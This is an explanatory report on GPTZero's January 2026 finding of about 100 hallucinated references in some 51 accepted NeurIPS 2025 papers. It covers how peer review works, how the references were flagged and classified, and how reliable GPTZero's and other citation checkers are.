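# The GPTZero report on hallucinated references in accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers

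## What are NeurIPS, peer review and a hallucinated reference?

NeurIPS is one of the leading conferences in artificial intelligence. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported on 4,841 research papers that the conference had accepted for its 2025 meeting. The report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 references from those papers that match no real work or give a real work invented details. About fifty papers contained at least one such reference, and all of them had passed review by other researchers.

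### NeurIPS and why acceptance matters

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began in 1987 and is run by a non-profit foundation. It is an annual meeting with invited talks, tutorials, workshops and presentations of refereed papers, which are papers that have passed peer review, according to the conference's home page (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2025 meeting took place in San Diego from 2 to 7 December, with a much smaller site in Mexico City. It had about 26,000 registrations, compared with 3,852 ten years earlier, according to a conference fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025).

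In many sciences, researchers publish in journals and go to conferences to discuss their work. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, the top conferences are also the main publishers. Accepted papers go into the conference proceedings, a permanent record that other researchers cite much as they would cite a journal.

Acceptance therefore matters a lot to a researcher's career. In the Fortune article *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reported that hiring and tenure often depend on how many peer-reviewed publications a researcher has. The big AI laboratories also recruit at the conference, where a strong showing can lead directly to a job offer.

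### From submission to publication

In peer review, other specialists judge a paper before publication. At NeurIPS 2025 the process took about four months, during which authors could not change their papers.

Authors had to submit their papers by 15 May. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) limited the main text to nine pages. The references came after the main text and did not count towards the limit. Authors also had to remove anything that identified them, because reviewing was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

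Reviewers then had from 29 May to 2 July to write their reviews. NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025) set a minimum of three reviews for each paper. In its announcement of new rules on responsible reviewing, NeurIPS (2025) required each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, so many reviewers had papers of their own under review at the same conference.

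Reviewers filled in a form, reproduced in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), with a written assessment and a set of scores. They rated quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the paper overall from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Under originality, they had to consider whether the authors explained how their work differed from earlier work and cited the relevant papers. The form had no question about whether the cited papers existed, though the NeurIPS board told Goldman that reviewers in 2025 had instructions to flag hallucinations. Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and could choose 3, "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

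At the end of July, the authors read the reviews and answered them in writing. They could argue, clarify and report new results, but they could not upload a revised paper at this stage (NeurIPS, 2025).

The area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, handled the next step. NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) made area chairs responsible for the quality of the reviews and for leading the discussion among reviewers and authors. The area chair then wrote a meta-review, weighing the reviews against the authors' response and explaining a recommendation to accept or reject. A senior area chair, who supervised about ten area chairs, checked the recommendations to keep standards consistent. The program chairs, who run the process, made the final decisions with the senior area chairs, and authors received the results on 18 September.

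After acceptance, authors had until 23 October to prepare the camera-ready version, which goes into the proceedings. They could add one page, make modest edits to the title and abstract, and revise the paper in light of the reviews. The timetable included no further review after that, so a published reference list can differ from the one the reviewers saw.

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS's main track, the general stream of research papers, received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). Datasets and position papers had separate tracks. The chairs had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. Three reviews per paper would mean nearly 65,000 reviews, or about three per reviewer, and each area chair would have handled about 13 papers.

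The conference had received 9,467 submissions in 2020, so the number had grown by 128% in five years. Shmatko and colleagues quote the same two totals but miscalculate the growth as more than 220%. The chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale raised the chance that less experienced people would handle a paper. Many of the 2025 area chairs were new to the role at NeurIPS.

### The parts and purposes of a reference

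A research paper ends with a list of the works it cites. A short marker in the text, usually a number or a surname and year, links a statement to an entry in that list. For example, a full reference to *Deep learning*, a review article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, gives the three names, the title, the journal *Nature*, the year 2015, volume 521, issue 7553, pages 436–444, and the identifying code 10.1038/nature14539.

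Each part of a reference has a different use. The authors' names show whose work it is and help a reader find more of it. The title shows the subject, and most people paste it into a search engine. The journal or conference, which researchers call the venue, shows where to look and what sort of checking the work has probably had. The year helps a reader work out what the authors could have known. An article from 2015, for example, could not cover ChatGPT. The volume and page numbers give the exact place in the journal, so a reader can look there even if the title is wrong.

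The code at the end is a DOI (digital object identifier). It belongs to only one work, and anyone can enter it on the DOI website to find that work. Papers on arXiv, the server where AI researchers post their work before or alongside formal publication, have numbers that serve the same purpose.

Much of the information in a reference overlaps, so when one part of a genuine reference is wrong, a reader can usually still find the work through the others. The overlap also makes an invented reference fairly easy to expose if somebody checks it, because its title, page numbers and identifier tend to lead to different articles or nowhere, rather than to the same article.

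*Ten simple rules for responsible referencing* (Penders, 2018) explains that references show the evidence on which a study rests. A paper draws part of its credibility from the works it cites, so Penders tells authors to read those works in full. References also let other people retrace how a study was done. If a paper states that a method halves the error rate and cites an earlier experiment, a sceptical reader can check how big that experiment was and whether it measured the same thing. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that this matters especially in AI, where results are notoriously hard to reproduce. Tian has an interest in saying so because he sells a reference checker, but it is true regardless that a reader cannot trace a result back to an article that does not exist.

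Citations also give researchers credit. Penders calls them a form of scientific currency, because universities and funders use citation counts as a stand-in for quality. A false reference can deny credit to the people who did the work, or attach a researcher's name to a paper they never wrote.

Kirov, Marinchev and colleagues (2026), in *From prohibition to integration*, call citation indispensable for acknowledging debts and enabling verification, but say that a correct citation cannot establish that a claim is true. Readers can use it to trace where an idea came from, but they still have to judge the idea.

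### Typing errors and hallucinations

A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, including reference lists, so it can easily produce something that looks like a reference, with plausible surnames, a title containing the right technical words, a famous conference and a page range. Unless the model looks the work up in a search engine or database, nothing in this process checks that the work exists.

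Researchers call fluent but false output of this kind a hallucination. A 2023 study by Gravel and colleagues, cited by Kirov and colleagues, found that 69% of the references ChatGPT gave when asked medical questions were fabricated. That figure is too old to describe current models, many of which can search the web, but it gives an idea of how often a model without web search could fabricate references.

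A hallucinated reference is an entry in a reference list that matches no real work, or gives a real work invented authors, title or publication details, and that probably came from a language model. Outsiders didn't see the authors compile the list, so they have to infer the cause from the kind of error. The term doesn't imply that the authors meant to deceive anyone. However, in the handbook for its next conference, NeurIPS (2026) holds authors responsible for every reference and treats hallucinated ones as a violation of its code of conduct.

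Ordinary mistakes in reference lists are much older than language models, so a checker needs some way of telling the two apart. Shmatko and colleagues illustrate the difference with three versions of the "Deep learning" reference:

| Part | Real | Flawed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Y. LeCun, Y. Bengio, Geoff Hinton | Samuel LeCun Jackson |
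| Title | Deep learning | Deep leaning | Deep learning |
| Venue | Nature | Nature | Science & Nature |
| Volume | 521 | 521, issue 7553 | none |
| Pages | 436–444 | 436–444 | 23–45 |
| Year | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 |

The flawed version drops the "r" from "learning" and writes Geoff for Geoffrey, which are mistakes people make when typing in a hurry. It also adds the correct issue number. A reader can still find the right article from the journal, volume and pages.

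The hallucinated version has the right title, but it replaces LeCun, Bengio and Hinton with Samuel LeCun Jackson, who did not write the article. A typing mistake would not produce that change. The venue combines the names of two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, and the pages and year are also wrong.

GPTZero separates hallucinated references from ordinary mistakes by whether a person could plausibly have made the error, not by how much trouble it causes. One wrong digit in an identifier can be an ordinary slip even if it sends the reader to an unrelated paper. The Jackson entry counts as hallucinated even though a specialist could probably guess immediately which article was meant. That entry is easy to classify, but a reference with the right title and one wrong co-author is much harder.

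### GPTZero

Tian founded GPTZero, a Canadian startup, in January 2023 with Alex Cui, who is now its chief technology officer. The company raised $10 million from investors in 2024, according to Goldman. Tian and Cui wrote the NeurIPS report with three others.

The company became known for a detector that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of text. Critics have often faulted such detectors for flagging human writing as machine-written. The NeurIPS report relies mainly on another of the company's products, Hallucination Check, which searches the open web and academic databases for each reference in a document and flags those it cannot match. Tian argued to Goldman that this is a different class of problem, because whether a cited paper exists can be looked up. His point is fair, and anyone can repeat the search because the report prints the suspect references with a comment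 on what failed to match. But a search cannot establish whether a language model produced the faulty entry.

The report also advertises GPTZero's Hallucination Check, which it recommends to authors, reviewers and conference organisers and calls "the only tool of its kind". A month earlier, GPTZero had published a similar list for ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and Tian told Goldman that ICLR had since hired the company to check future submissions. An alarming count helps GPTZero's business, so readers have reason to be more careful with its totals and accuracy claims than with the individual references, which anyone can inspect.

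## What did the report find?

About 1% of the NeurIPS papers that GPTZero scanned contained at least one reference that the company listed as hallucinated. A month earlier, it had found a much higher rate in a sample of ICLR papers.

### The ICLR scan of December 2025

GPTZero released Hallucination Check in January 2025 and tried it on government and consultancy reports before research papers. For example, GPTZero counted 19 hallucinated references among the 141 in a Deloitte Australia report.

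The ICLR scan followed in December, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, describes a scan of 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers then under review for the 2026 meeting. The software flagged 90 papers with at least one reference it could not find online. The team checked these by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50 of them.

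The report found hallucinated references in 50 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. Esau and colleagues printed one example from each paper and gave no exact total for the references. People often misstate the result as 50 hallucinated references, as GPTZero does in the report itself.

GPTZero found hallucinated references in 50 of the 300 ICLR submissions it checked, or one in six. It didn't explain how it picked those papers, so the rate can't be reliably extended to all 20,000 submissions. Doing so would give more than 3,300 papers with hallucinated references, while the company predicted only that it would find hundreds. Cui told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that GPTZero was working with ICLR to check the remaining submissions before the conference announced its decisions (*Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*).

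ICLR posts its reviews online, so Esau and colleagues could print the average rating of each of the 50 papers. Twenty-eight averaged 3 out of 10 or lower, and only four averaged 6 or more, including two that averaged 8. The team said an 8 would almost certainly have got those two published, a remark that BetaKit mistakenly applied to all 50.

In four of the five best-rated papers, the suspect reference gives the wrong authors for a real work. One of the two papers rated 8 cites a well-known test of language models under its real title. The first three listed authors are correct, but the next seven did not write it, and some of them do not exist. Near the bottom of the list, a paper rated 1.5 credits an article to "MIT Climate Group" and gives example.com as its web address.

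Differences in the review stage may partly explain the gap between 17% at ICLR and about 1% at NeurIPS. The ICLR papers were still under review, and their ratings suggest that reviewers would have rejected most of the 50 with hallucinated references for other reasons. NeurIPS had rejected three quarters of its submissions before GPTZero scanned the rest. But without ratings for the other 250 ICLR papers, it is unclear whether hallucinated references were more common in weak papers or whether the whole sample was weak.

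A change of definition doesn't explain the gap, because the definition used for NeurIPS was broader and should have raised its rate. For ICLR, the company did not count a reference as hallucinated if its title and authors clearly matched a real work, even if the other details were wrong. For NeurIPS, it also counted invented journals and DOIs, and first names that a model had guessed from initials.

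### How many references, and how many papers?

Goldman first reported the NeurIPS finding in Fortune on 21 January 2026. Tian told Goldman it was more serious than the ICLR finding because these papers had passed review and appeared in the published proceedings. He said nobody had documented such a case at the top machine learning conference before.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, or 92%. Shmatko and colleagues do not say why they left out the other 449. TechCrunch's *Irony alert* mistakenly described the 4,841 as all of the accepted papers.

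Accounts differ on the number of hallucinated references. Shmatko and colleagues write that they discovered "100s", and Goldman reported "hundreds", but GPTZero's table has 100 entries. *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an October 2026 Fortune profile of the company's founders, gives the figure as "more than 100".

The table is almost certainly incomplete. GPTZero notes that the title of one listed reference, from a paper about using AI to label data, matches another hallucinated reference in the same paper, but the table doesn't include that other reference. The column heading also describes the entries as examples. Still, outsiders can't check references that the company hasn't published, so 100 is the safest number to use.

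The report gives two figures for the number of papers, "over 51" in the introduction and 53 in the table's heading. (The subtitle, taken literally, gives at least 100, which is presumably a mistake.) The inconsistency immediately carried over into press coverage, where Goldman's article gave 53 and TechCrunch's gave 51.

As of June 2026, the table contained 100 entries under 51 different titles, but the heading above it still gave 53. Two papers may have been dropped during editing, or someone may have miscounted; Shmatko and colleagues do not explain the difference. The better figure is 51, because anyone can reproduce it by counting the titles.

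Luckily the choice hardly matters for the percentage:

- 53 ÷ 4,841 = 1.09%
- 51 ÷ 4,841 = 1.05%

Both round to 1.1%, the figure the NeurIPS board used in its reply to Goldman. The board wrote "even if 1.1%", so it was accepting the number for the sake of argument without confirming it.

### Why 1.1% is a minimum

The true share is probably higher. If the 449 unscanned papers resembled the others, they would add about five to the total. Cui told The Decoder that the company had not yet examined the papers' appendices, where he expected more hallucinations because fewer people read them. GPTZero's definition also leaves out a language model's more ordinary-looking mistakes. If the company did find hundreds of hallucinated references, some of the unpublished ones may come from papers outside the table. Russinovich (2026) has since made a larger count in *Phantom References*.

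False positives could lower the figure. A GPTZero staff member looked at every flagged reference, but 22 of the 51 papers have only one entry in the table, and each would be removed if that entry turned out to be a human mistake. Even if all 22 were removed, which is very unlikely, 29 papers would remain, or 0.6% of those scanned.

TechCrunch played down the result on different grounds. Each paper cites dozens of works, so the site called 100 false references among tens of thousands "statistically, zero". Even if each paper had only 24 references, the scanned papers would contain about 116,000, and fewer than one in a thousand would be on GPTZero's list.

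But TechCrunch also called the result "not statistically significant", which misuses the term. A significance test shows whether chance could plausibly explain a pattern in a sample. GPTZero checked nearly all of the accepted papers and reported what it found, so there is no such pattern to test. Hallucinated references are a very small share of all the references, but because each paper lists many, about 1% of the papers contain at least one.

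### Which papers and institutions?

Most of the papers have only one or two entries in the table:

| Hallucinated references in the paper | Papers | Total references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 |
| **All** | **51** | **100** |

Four papers account for 28 of the 100 references. One of them, with 13, is about measuring how uncertain a language model is. The Decoder reported 15 for that paper, two more than the table lists.

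In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, studied the same 100 entries more closely. Ansari took the figure of 53 papers from the heading, so the paper reports 49 papers with one or two hallucinated references, but the table has 47.

The number of hallucinated references per paper has a single peak, at one or two, with four papers scattered at higher counts. Ansari calls this spread "bimodal", which would mean that it has two separate peaks, and infers that most authors used AI cautiously to polish a reference list or fill gaps, while a few relied on it throughout.

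The number of bad references is also weak evidence of how much of a paper a model wrote. Someone could have a model write an entire paper and end up with one bad reference, or write every sentence by hand and end up with several after asking a model for a dozen references the night before the deadline.

GPTZero also ran its AI-text detector on the papers, which gives some evidence on this point. Tian told Goldman that around half of the papers with hallucinated references were likely to be AI-generated or showed a lot of AI use. In the table, 22 of the 51 papers (43%) are marked for AI text. Twenty of these are marked as a likely mix of human and AI writing and only two as likely AI-generated, so Tian's "half" is mostly mixed papers.

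None of the four papers with the most hallucinated references is marked. The 29 unmarked papers contain 64 of the 100 references, and the 22 marked papers contain the other 36. AI-text detectors make mistakes, but these results don't support the idea that a paper with many false references is machine-written.

The report also doesn't establish whether AI-written papers are more likely to contain hallucinated references, because Shmatko and colleagues do not say how many of the other 4,790 papers the detector flagged as AI-written.

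The company also published a chart of the authors' institutions. According to The Decoder, New York University comes first and Google last, with several other leading American universities in between. Ansari also names Cambridge, MIT and the biotechnology company Genentech.

GPTZero's chart is a poor way to rank institutions because of how it counts hallucinated references. Every institution with an author on a paper gets the full number of that paper's hallucinated references, however many authors it contributed. One paper can therefore raise the counts of several institutions. The Decoder traced the largest number of hallucinations to a paper from New York University, presumably the one with 13, so that paper probably accounts for much of the university's first-place ranking.

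The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of papers each institution has at the conference, so a university with a hundred has far more chances to appear than one with three. The chart is good evidence that the problem affects famous institutions, but it can't be used to identify the careless ones.

### Five kinds of hallucinated reference

Ansari sorted the 100 entries by what was wrong with them, giving each a main code for the fault a human checker would notice most easily and a second code for another fault. Ansari also picked one example of each kind and rated how hard it would be to detect.

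| Kind | What is wrong | Main code | Second code | Difficulty of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches a real work | 66 | 1 | Easy |
| Partial corruption | Real details mixed with false ones | 27 | 3 | Hard |
| Another paper's identifier | The code or link leads to a different work | 4 | 29 | Very hard |
| Placeholder | Template text that nobody filled in | 2 | 4 | Trivial |
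| Plausible title | The title suits the field but matches no work | 1 | 63 | Medium |

The example of total fabrication is a citation to an article about avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", supposedly published in an engineering journal in 2021. The names are common placeholders, which should make a reader suspicious, and the DOI and web address are fake.

Other invented references are recognizable by their page or volume numbers. Two papers each contain a false reference with a page range that starts at 1234. Another false reference cites volume 14 of a finance journal that has no volume 14.

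Many of the hallucinated references are much harder to notice. A paper on event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images, cites "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras". The entry lists four ordinary-looking author names and a real 2023 conference, and the title is what a specialist would expect. It would pass unnoticed in a list of fifty references, but a search of the conference proceedings would show that the paper isn't there.

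References that are only partly wrong take more work to check. One entry attributes "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" to nine researchers and gives the year as 2020. The nine did write a paper together that year, but its title, publisher, volume and page range are different. Someone who recognises the names may accept the entry, and a search for them will bring up a real paper, so the checker has to compare the details one by one.

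However, most machine learning researchers would immediately spot the error in some entries of this mixed type, such as one in a paper on recommendation systems. It credits DeepFM, a method for predicting which links people will click, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. They are famous for Adam, a method for training neural networks, and the rest of the entry comes from their paper on Adam.

Ansari's example of a reference that uses another paper's identifier is an entry about few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples. The entry's arXiv number works but belongs to a paper with a different title and different authors. Ansari rates this as very hard to detect because a reviewer may see that the link works and check no further. That seems too pessimistic, since a person who follows the link will see the wrong title at the top of the page. Software that only tests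 whether links work is much more likely to miss the problem.

Anyone who read the full published reference list would have noticed the placeholder example without searching for the source. In a paper about simulated robots, the reference for a driving benchmark lists "Firstname Lastname and Others" as the author and ends with a note that the link is "to be updated". A second reference in the same paper has the same invented author.

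Only one entry has "plausible title" as its main code. It credits a 2023 work on the inner workings of GPT-2, an early language model, to "Nanda, N." Neel Nanda is a real researcher who wrote several similar pieces that year. Ansari rates the entry as medium, but it may be the hardest of the five to rule out. It has no journal, page numbers or link, so a checker has only the name, year and title. A search that finds nothing could have missed a blog post.

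### How far can the classification be trusted?

Ansari sorted the material alone. In studies like this, two people usually do the sorting separately and report how often they agree, which shows whether the categories are clear enough for others to use. These categories overlap a lot. For instance, the Nanda entry combines a real researcher with a work they apparently never wrote, which also fits one of Ansari's definitions of partial corruption. Ansari concedes that the line between partial corruption and total fabrication can be unclear.

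The study's main conclusion is that all 100 entries showed "compound" failure, meaning each had more than one kind of fault. The coding procedure guaranteed this result, because it required a second code for every entry and had no category for a single fault. Ansari nevertheless presents the result as a discovery about how language models invent references and as the reason reviewers miss them.

The most common second code was "plausible title", as one would expect from a language model. Ansari writes that the fabrications anticipate how people check references, but the data can be explained without assuming this.

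Some of Ansari's counts do not fit the table. Ansari defines the misuse of another paper's identifier as a valid arXiv number, DOI or web address that leads to the wrong work, and counts 33 entries with this fault, 4 as the main fault and 29 as the second. Under that definition the figure of 33 cannot be right, because only 25 of the 100 entries have an arXiv number, DOI or web address, and three of those are incomplete. According to GPTZero's comments, an arXiv number leads to a different paper in 13 cases.

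The placeholder count is too low for a different reason. Besides the two "Firstname Lastname" entries, three have arXiv numbers that end in four X's, and one has a co-author called "AnotherAuthor Zhang". That makes six, which matches Ansari's total for main and second codes combined, so the other four entries presumably have placeholder as their second code. Yet the main code was for the most noticeable fault, and a row of X's is easier to notice than an author who doesn't exist.

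Ansari's largest category is total fabrication, with 66 entries, and that count is probably too high. The category is only for entries that have no overlap with any real work, which leaves 34 outside it. But in GPTZero's comments, a little over 40 entries have a title close to a real one, authors who have published together, or some other likely original, so some of these must be among Ansari's 66. Going by the comments, roughly speaking, a bit more than half of the entries have no recognisable source and the rest have at least a trace of one.

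This matters because Ansari concludes from the 66 that language models invent references from scratch more often than they garble real ones. (Ansari allows that a model may have learned one of the entries from a faulty earlier preprint.) But one of the study's own examples looks more like a garbled real reference. A paper about automated scientific discovery cites "Mineclip", by Mehdi Azabou and others, which Ansari treats as a total fabrication with another paper's arXiv number attached.

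The paper's authors, however, told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and they supplied the correct one, "Mine your own view", a real 2021 paper whose first author is Mehdi Azabou. The false version kept the first author and the word "Mine" but changed almost everything else. The original would have been very hard to recognise without the authors' correction, and other entries among the 66 could also have started as references to real papers.

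## How were the references checked, and how reliable is the check?

GPTZero used software to flag suspect references, and an employee then decided which were hallucinated. The software also flags genuine references, probably more often than false ones, so the result depends mainly on the employee's judgement. That judgement looks sound for most of the 100 published entries. For a few, a copying slip or a faulty database record would explain the error at least as well as a language model's involvement.

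### From PDF to verdict

Cui told Goldman that the software extracts a paper's references, searches for each one online, and compares the authors, title, venue and link with what it finds. It flags the reference if the search finds nothing, or if the closest work matches only in part. Ansari lists Google Scholar, PubMed, arXiv and Crossref (a large registry of DOIs) among the databases the software uses.

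One NeurIPS paper, for example, cites "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding" with the right conference and year, and a search for the title finds the real paper. But the entry names three authors, and only one surname, Leviathan, is that of a real author, so the match is partial.

A flag only means that someone should check the reference. Shmatko and colleagues note that many archival documents and unpublished works have no online match, and recommend that a person confirm every flag. A member of GPTZero's machine-learning team did this for the NeurIPS papers, according to Goldman. The company hasn't published the number of flags, how many of them the reviewer dismissed, or whether a second person checked the hard cases.

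### What counts as a "vibe citation"?

The reviewer also had to judge where each error came from. Shmatko and colleagues define a "vibe citation", their name for a hallucinated reference, as one that likely resulted from the use of generative AI. The name is modelled on "vibe coding", or writing software by telling a language model what you want. They list three kinds of error that are common in the output of language models but rare in human writing:

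- combining or paraphrasing the titles, authors or locators (details such as page numbers) of one or more real works
- inventing the authors, title, web address, DOI, publisher, journal or conference
- changing a real work's authors or title by guessing a first name from an initial, adding or dropping authors, or paraphrasing the title

The definition excludes obvious spelling mistakes, dead links, missing locators and any other error that a person could plausibly have made.

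That last exclusion is very broad, because people make some of the listed errors too. Dropping an author is on the list of vibe-citation errors, yet the report classes a reference with a missing author as merely flawed in one of its own examples. The reference is to a technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, a language model for mathematics, and the example leaves out the second author. The hallucinated version of the same reference is a much clearer case, because it lists the authors as "A. Yang, B. Yang, C. Yang" and has an arXiv number that would date it to September 2029.

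Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about a single missing co-author. Shmatko and colleagues don't report any test of how often that would happen.

### Two different accuracy claims

GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate. Shmatko and colleagues give a different measure, writing that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references but has a higher rate of false positives (genuine references that it flags). They don't give the false-positive rate.

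Accuracy is the share of the tool's decisions that are right, across both genuine and false references. Almost all references are genuine, so a program that approved every one would be more than 99% accurate on these papers without catching any false ones. The report's claim covers only the references that really are faulty. Neither figure measures how often a flag is right, which is what an accused author would want to know.

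In this example, the number of papers is real, but the other starting figures are assumptions. Suppose that each of the 4,841 papers has 50 references, that 400 of all these references are hallucinated, and that the software catches 99% of the hallucinated ones but can't find 0.5% of the genuine ones.

| | References | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 400 | 396 | 4 |
| Genuine | 241,650 | 1,208 | 240,442 |
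| **All** | **242,050** | **1,604** | **240,446** |

In this example, the software classifies 99.5% of references correctly and catches 99 out of 100 hallucinated ones, so both of GPTZero's claims are true. But only 396 of the 1,604 references it flags, about a quarter, are hallucinated. Genuine references outnumber hallucinated ones by about 600 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on the genuine ones produces most of the flags.

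Half a percent is a reasonable guess for the rate of unconfirmed flags, based on GPTZero's ICLR scan. In that scan, 40 of the 90 flagged papers had no confirmed hallucinated reference. If those 40 papers and the 210 unflagged ones had 50 references each, at least 40 of their 12,500 references, or 0.3%, had unconfirmed flags. The rate would be higher if some papers had several such flags.

The result therefore depends on the human check, which has to be very accurate. If the reviewer in the illustration wrongly upheld one in twenty of the 1,208 false flags, about 60 genuine references would end up on a list of roughly 450.

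### Tests by outsiders

In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested GPTZero's checker and got much worse results than the company claims. They took real references and altered many of them, usually by changing one detail such as the title, an author or the year. The checker caught 757 of 1,122 altered references (67%) and wrongly flagged 372 of 1,001 genuine ones (37%).

There are good reasons not to apply these rates to the NeurIPS scan. Li and colleagues were testing their own rival checker, CiteTracer, which performed far better. Their altered references were also harder to catch than typical hallucinations, which often contain more than one error. CiteTracer detected an average of 2.24 different errors per reference in the false references that conference organisers had found in real submissions. GPTZero would also presumably class some of the test cases, such as a year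 off by one, as ordinary human mistakes.

The 37% rate can't apply to the ICLR scan either. If the software had flagged more than a third of the genuine references there, practically every paper would have had a flag, but 210 of the 300 had none. Flags about publication years may explain some of the difference. GPTZero's checker reported a wrong year for about a third of the test references whose year was not the altered detail, perhaps partly because papers often appear on arXiv one year and at a conference the next. A person can dismiss such a flag in seconds, or a company can set its software to ignore it.

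Other checkers have the same trade-off between catching more hallucinated references and flagging fewer real ones. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested two general language models, both since superseded, on 3,586 real and 2,500 hallucinated references. GPT-5.2 flagged no real references but missed more hallucinated ones than the most sensitive systems did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most hallucinated references but also flagged many real ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found similar differences among specialised tools and recommends checking every warning by hand. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate when it automatically screened its 2026 submissions.

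One outside group, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), checked GPTZero's NeurIPS list directly. In *Hallucination Detector*, they ran the 100 entries through a tool that looks for the closest real work in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. The tool scores each match out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title, 25% on the authors and 15% on the venue. It classed 66 entries as likely hallucinated (below 60), 28 as partial matches (60 to 79) and six as real.

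GPTZero may still be right about the six accepted entries, because their titles are identical or nearly identical to real ones and the title counts for most of the score. For two of them, the tool failed to extract any authors, so it used the title score again in place of the author score. Another has three of its four authors right, which fits an entry in GPTZero's table for MuSR, a test of reasoning. That entry adds an author, leaves out two others and names the wrong conference.

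Neralla and colleagues note that their counts of 66 and 28 are close to Ansari's 66 total fabrications and 27 partial corruptions, and take this as support for both classifications. The similarity is probably largely a coincidence, because the two studies define the partial category differently. Neralla and colleagues' partial matches mostly have a real title and the wrong authors. Ansari's partial corruptions also include real authors with a false title, which would score below 60 on Neralla and colleagues' scale.

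A more basic limit, which Neralla and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test included only references that GPTZero had already classed as hallucinated. A tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so the test can't estimate how many genuine references either tool would wrongly flag. It does give independent evidence that most of the published entries have no good match in a very large database.

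### The re-audit that went from 17% to 0.14%

Another study shows how badly an automatic check can fail. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) examined 50 survey papers about language models on arXiv, none of them from GPTZero's list. In the first version, released in January 2026, the same month as the NeurIPS report, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references could not be traced to any existing work and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination.

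A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, and İlter re-examined the data. The second version, from November 2026, withdraws the figure and finds 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

Most of the difference came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. The extraction often lost the spaces between words, so a DOI ran into the text after it. The program then looked up the DOI with "URLhttps" attached to the end, got no result and recorded a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 references that the first version classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and another 33 had lost part of their identifier.

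The first version classed 939 references as phantoms. İlter traced each one back to the original papers, and the new check verified 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and seem to have been bits of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabricated references. The old program also failed to extract any references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13.

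For the second version, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files, which avoids the PDF problem. The new program also separated references it couldn't find from those it couldn't check, for instance because a database didn't respond. Only five of the 49 candidates from its first pass were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches, because their titles resembled real ones. İlter found them by going through 326 doubtful references with help from the language model Claude. No second person checked the verdicts, so the 13 could be off by a few, but not by enough to support the 17% figure.

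GPTZero's checker also works from PDFs, according to Li and colleagues, and its table shows some of the same extraction errors. It gives the location of one article as "13(127137):3", where the NeurIPS paper prints "13(127-137):3". Such an error can cause a false flag, but anyone who compares the entry with the paper will notice it. All the entries in the table are recognisable as references, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain many of them.

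The reviewer sees only the references that the software flags, so a human check can do little about false negatives, the hallucinated references that the software failed to extract or accepted because the title and link looked right. Two of İlter's 13 fabrications had the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted, so following the link would have seemed to confirm them.

### Can an error show that someone used AI?

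İlter cautions that the remaining fabrications could have come from a language model, an author working from memory, or a reference manager with a faulty source. The cause is similarly uncertain for several of GPTZero's entries.

The paper that credits DeepFM to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba is a good example. Computer scientists usually keep their references in BibTeX, a file format with separate fields for the author, title, year and other details. They often add a reference by copying an existing one and replacing the contents. Someone who copied the entry for Kingma and Ba's Adam paper, pasted in the DeepFM title and forgot to change the other fields would produce exactly this reference. It fits GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated reference because it combines two real works. But every detail is real and only the title comes from the second work, so a half-finished edit seems the more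 likely cause.

The entry with the missing hyphen probably has a different origin. *MaterialRefGS* (2025), a paper on reconstructing shiny objects from photographs, cites an article called "Physically-based rendering" and lists its author as "Why Physically-Based Rendering", which looks like a heading that some program mistook for a name. The entry also has a page range where the issue number should be. GPTZero notes in its comment that the publisher, issue, year and pages match a real article.

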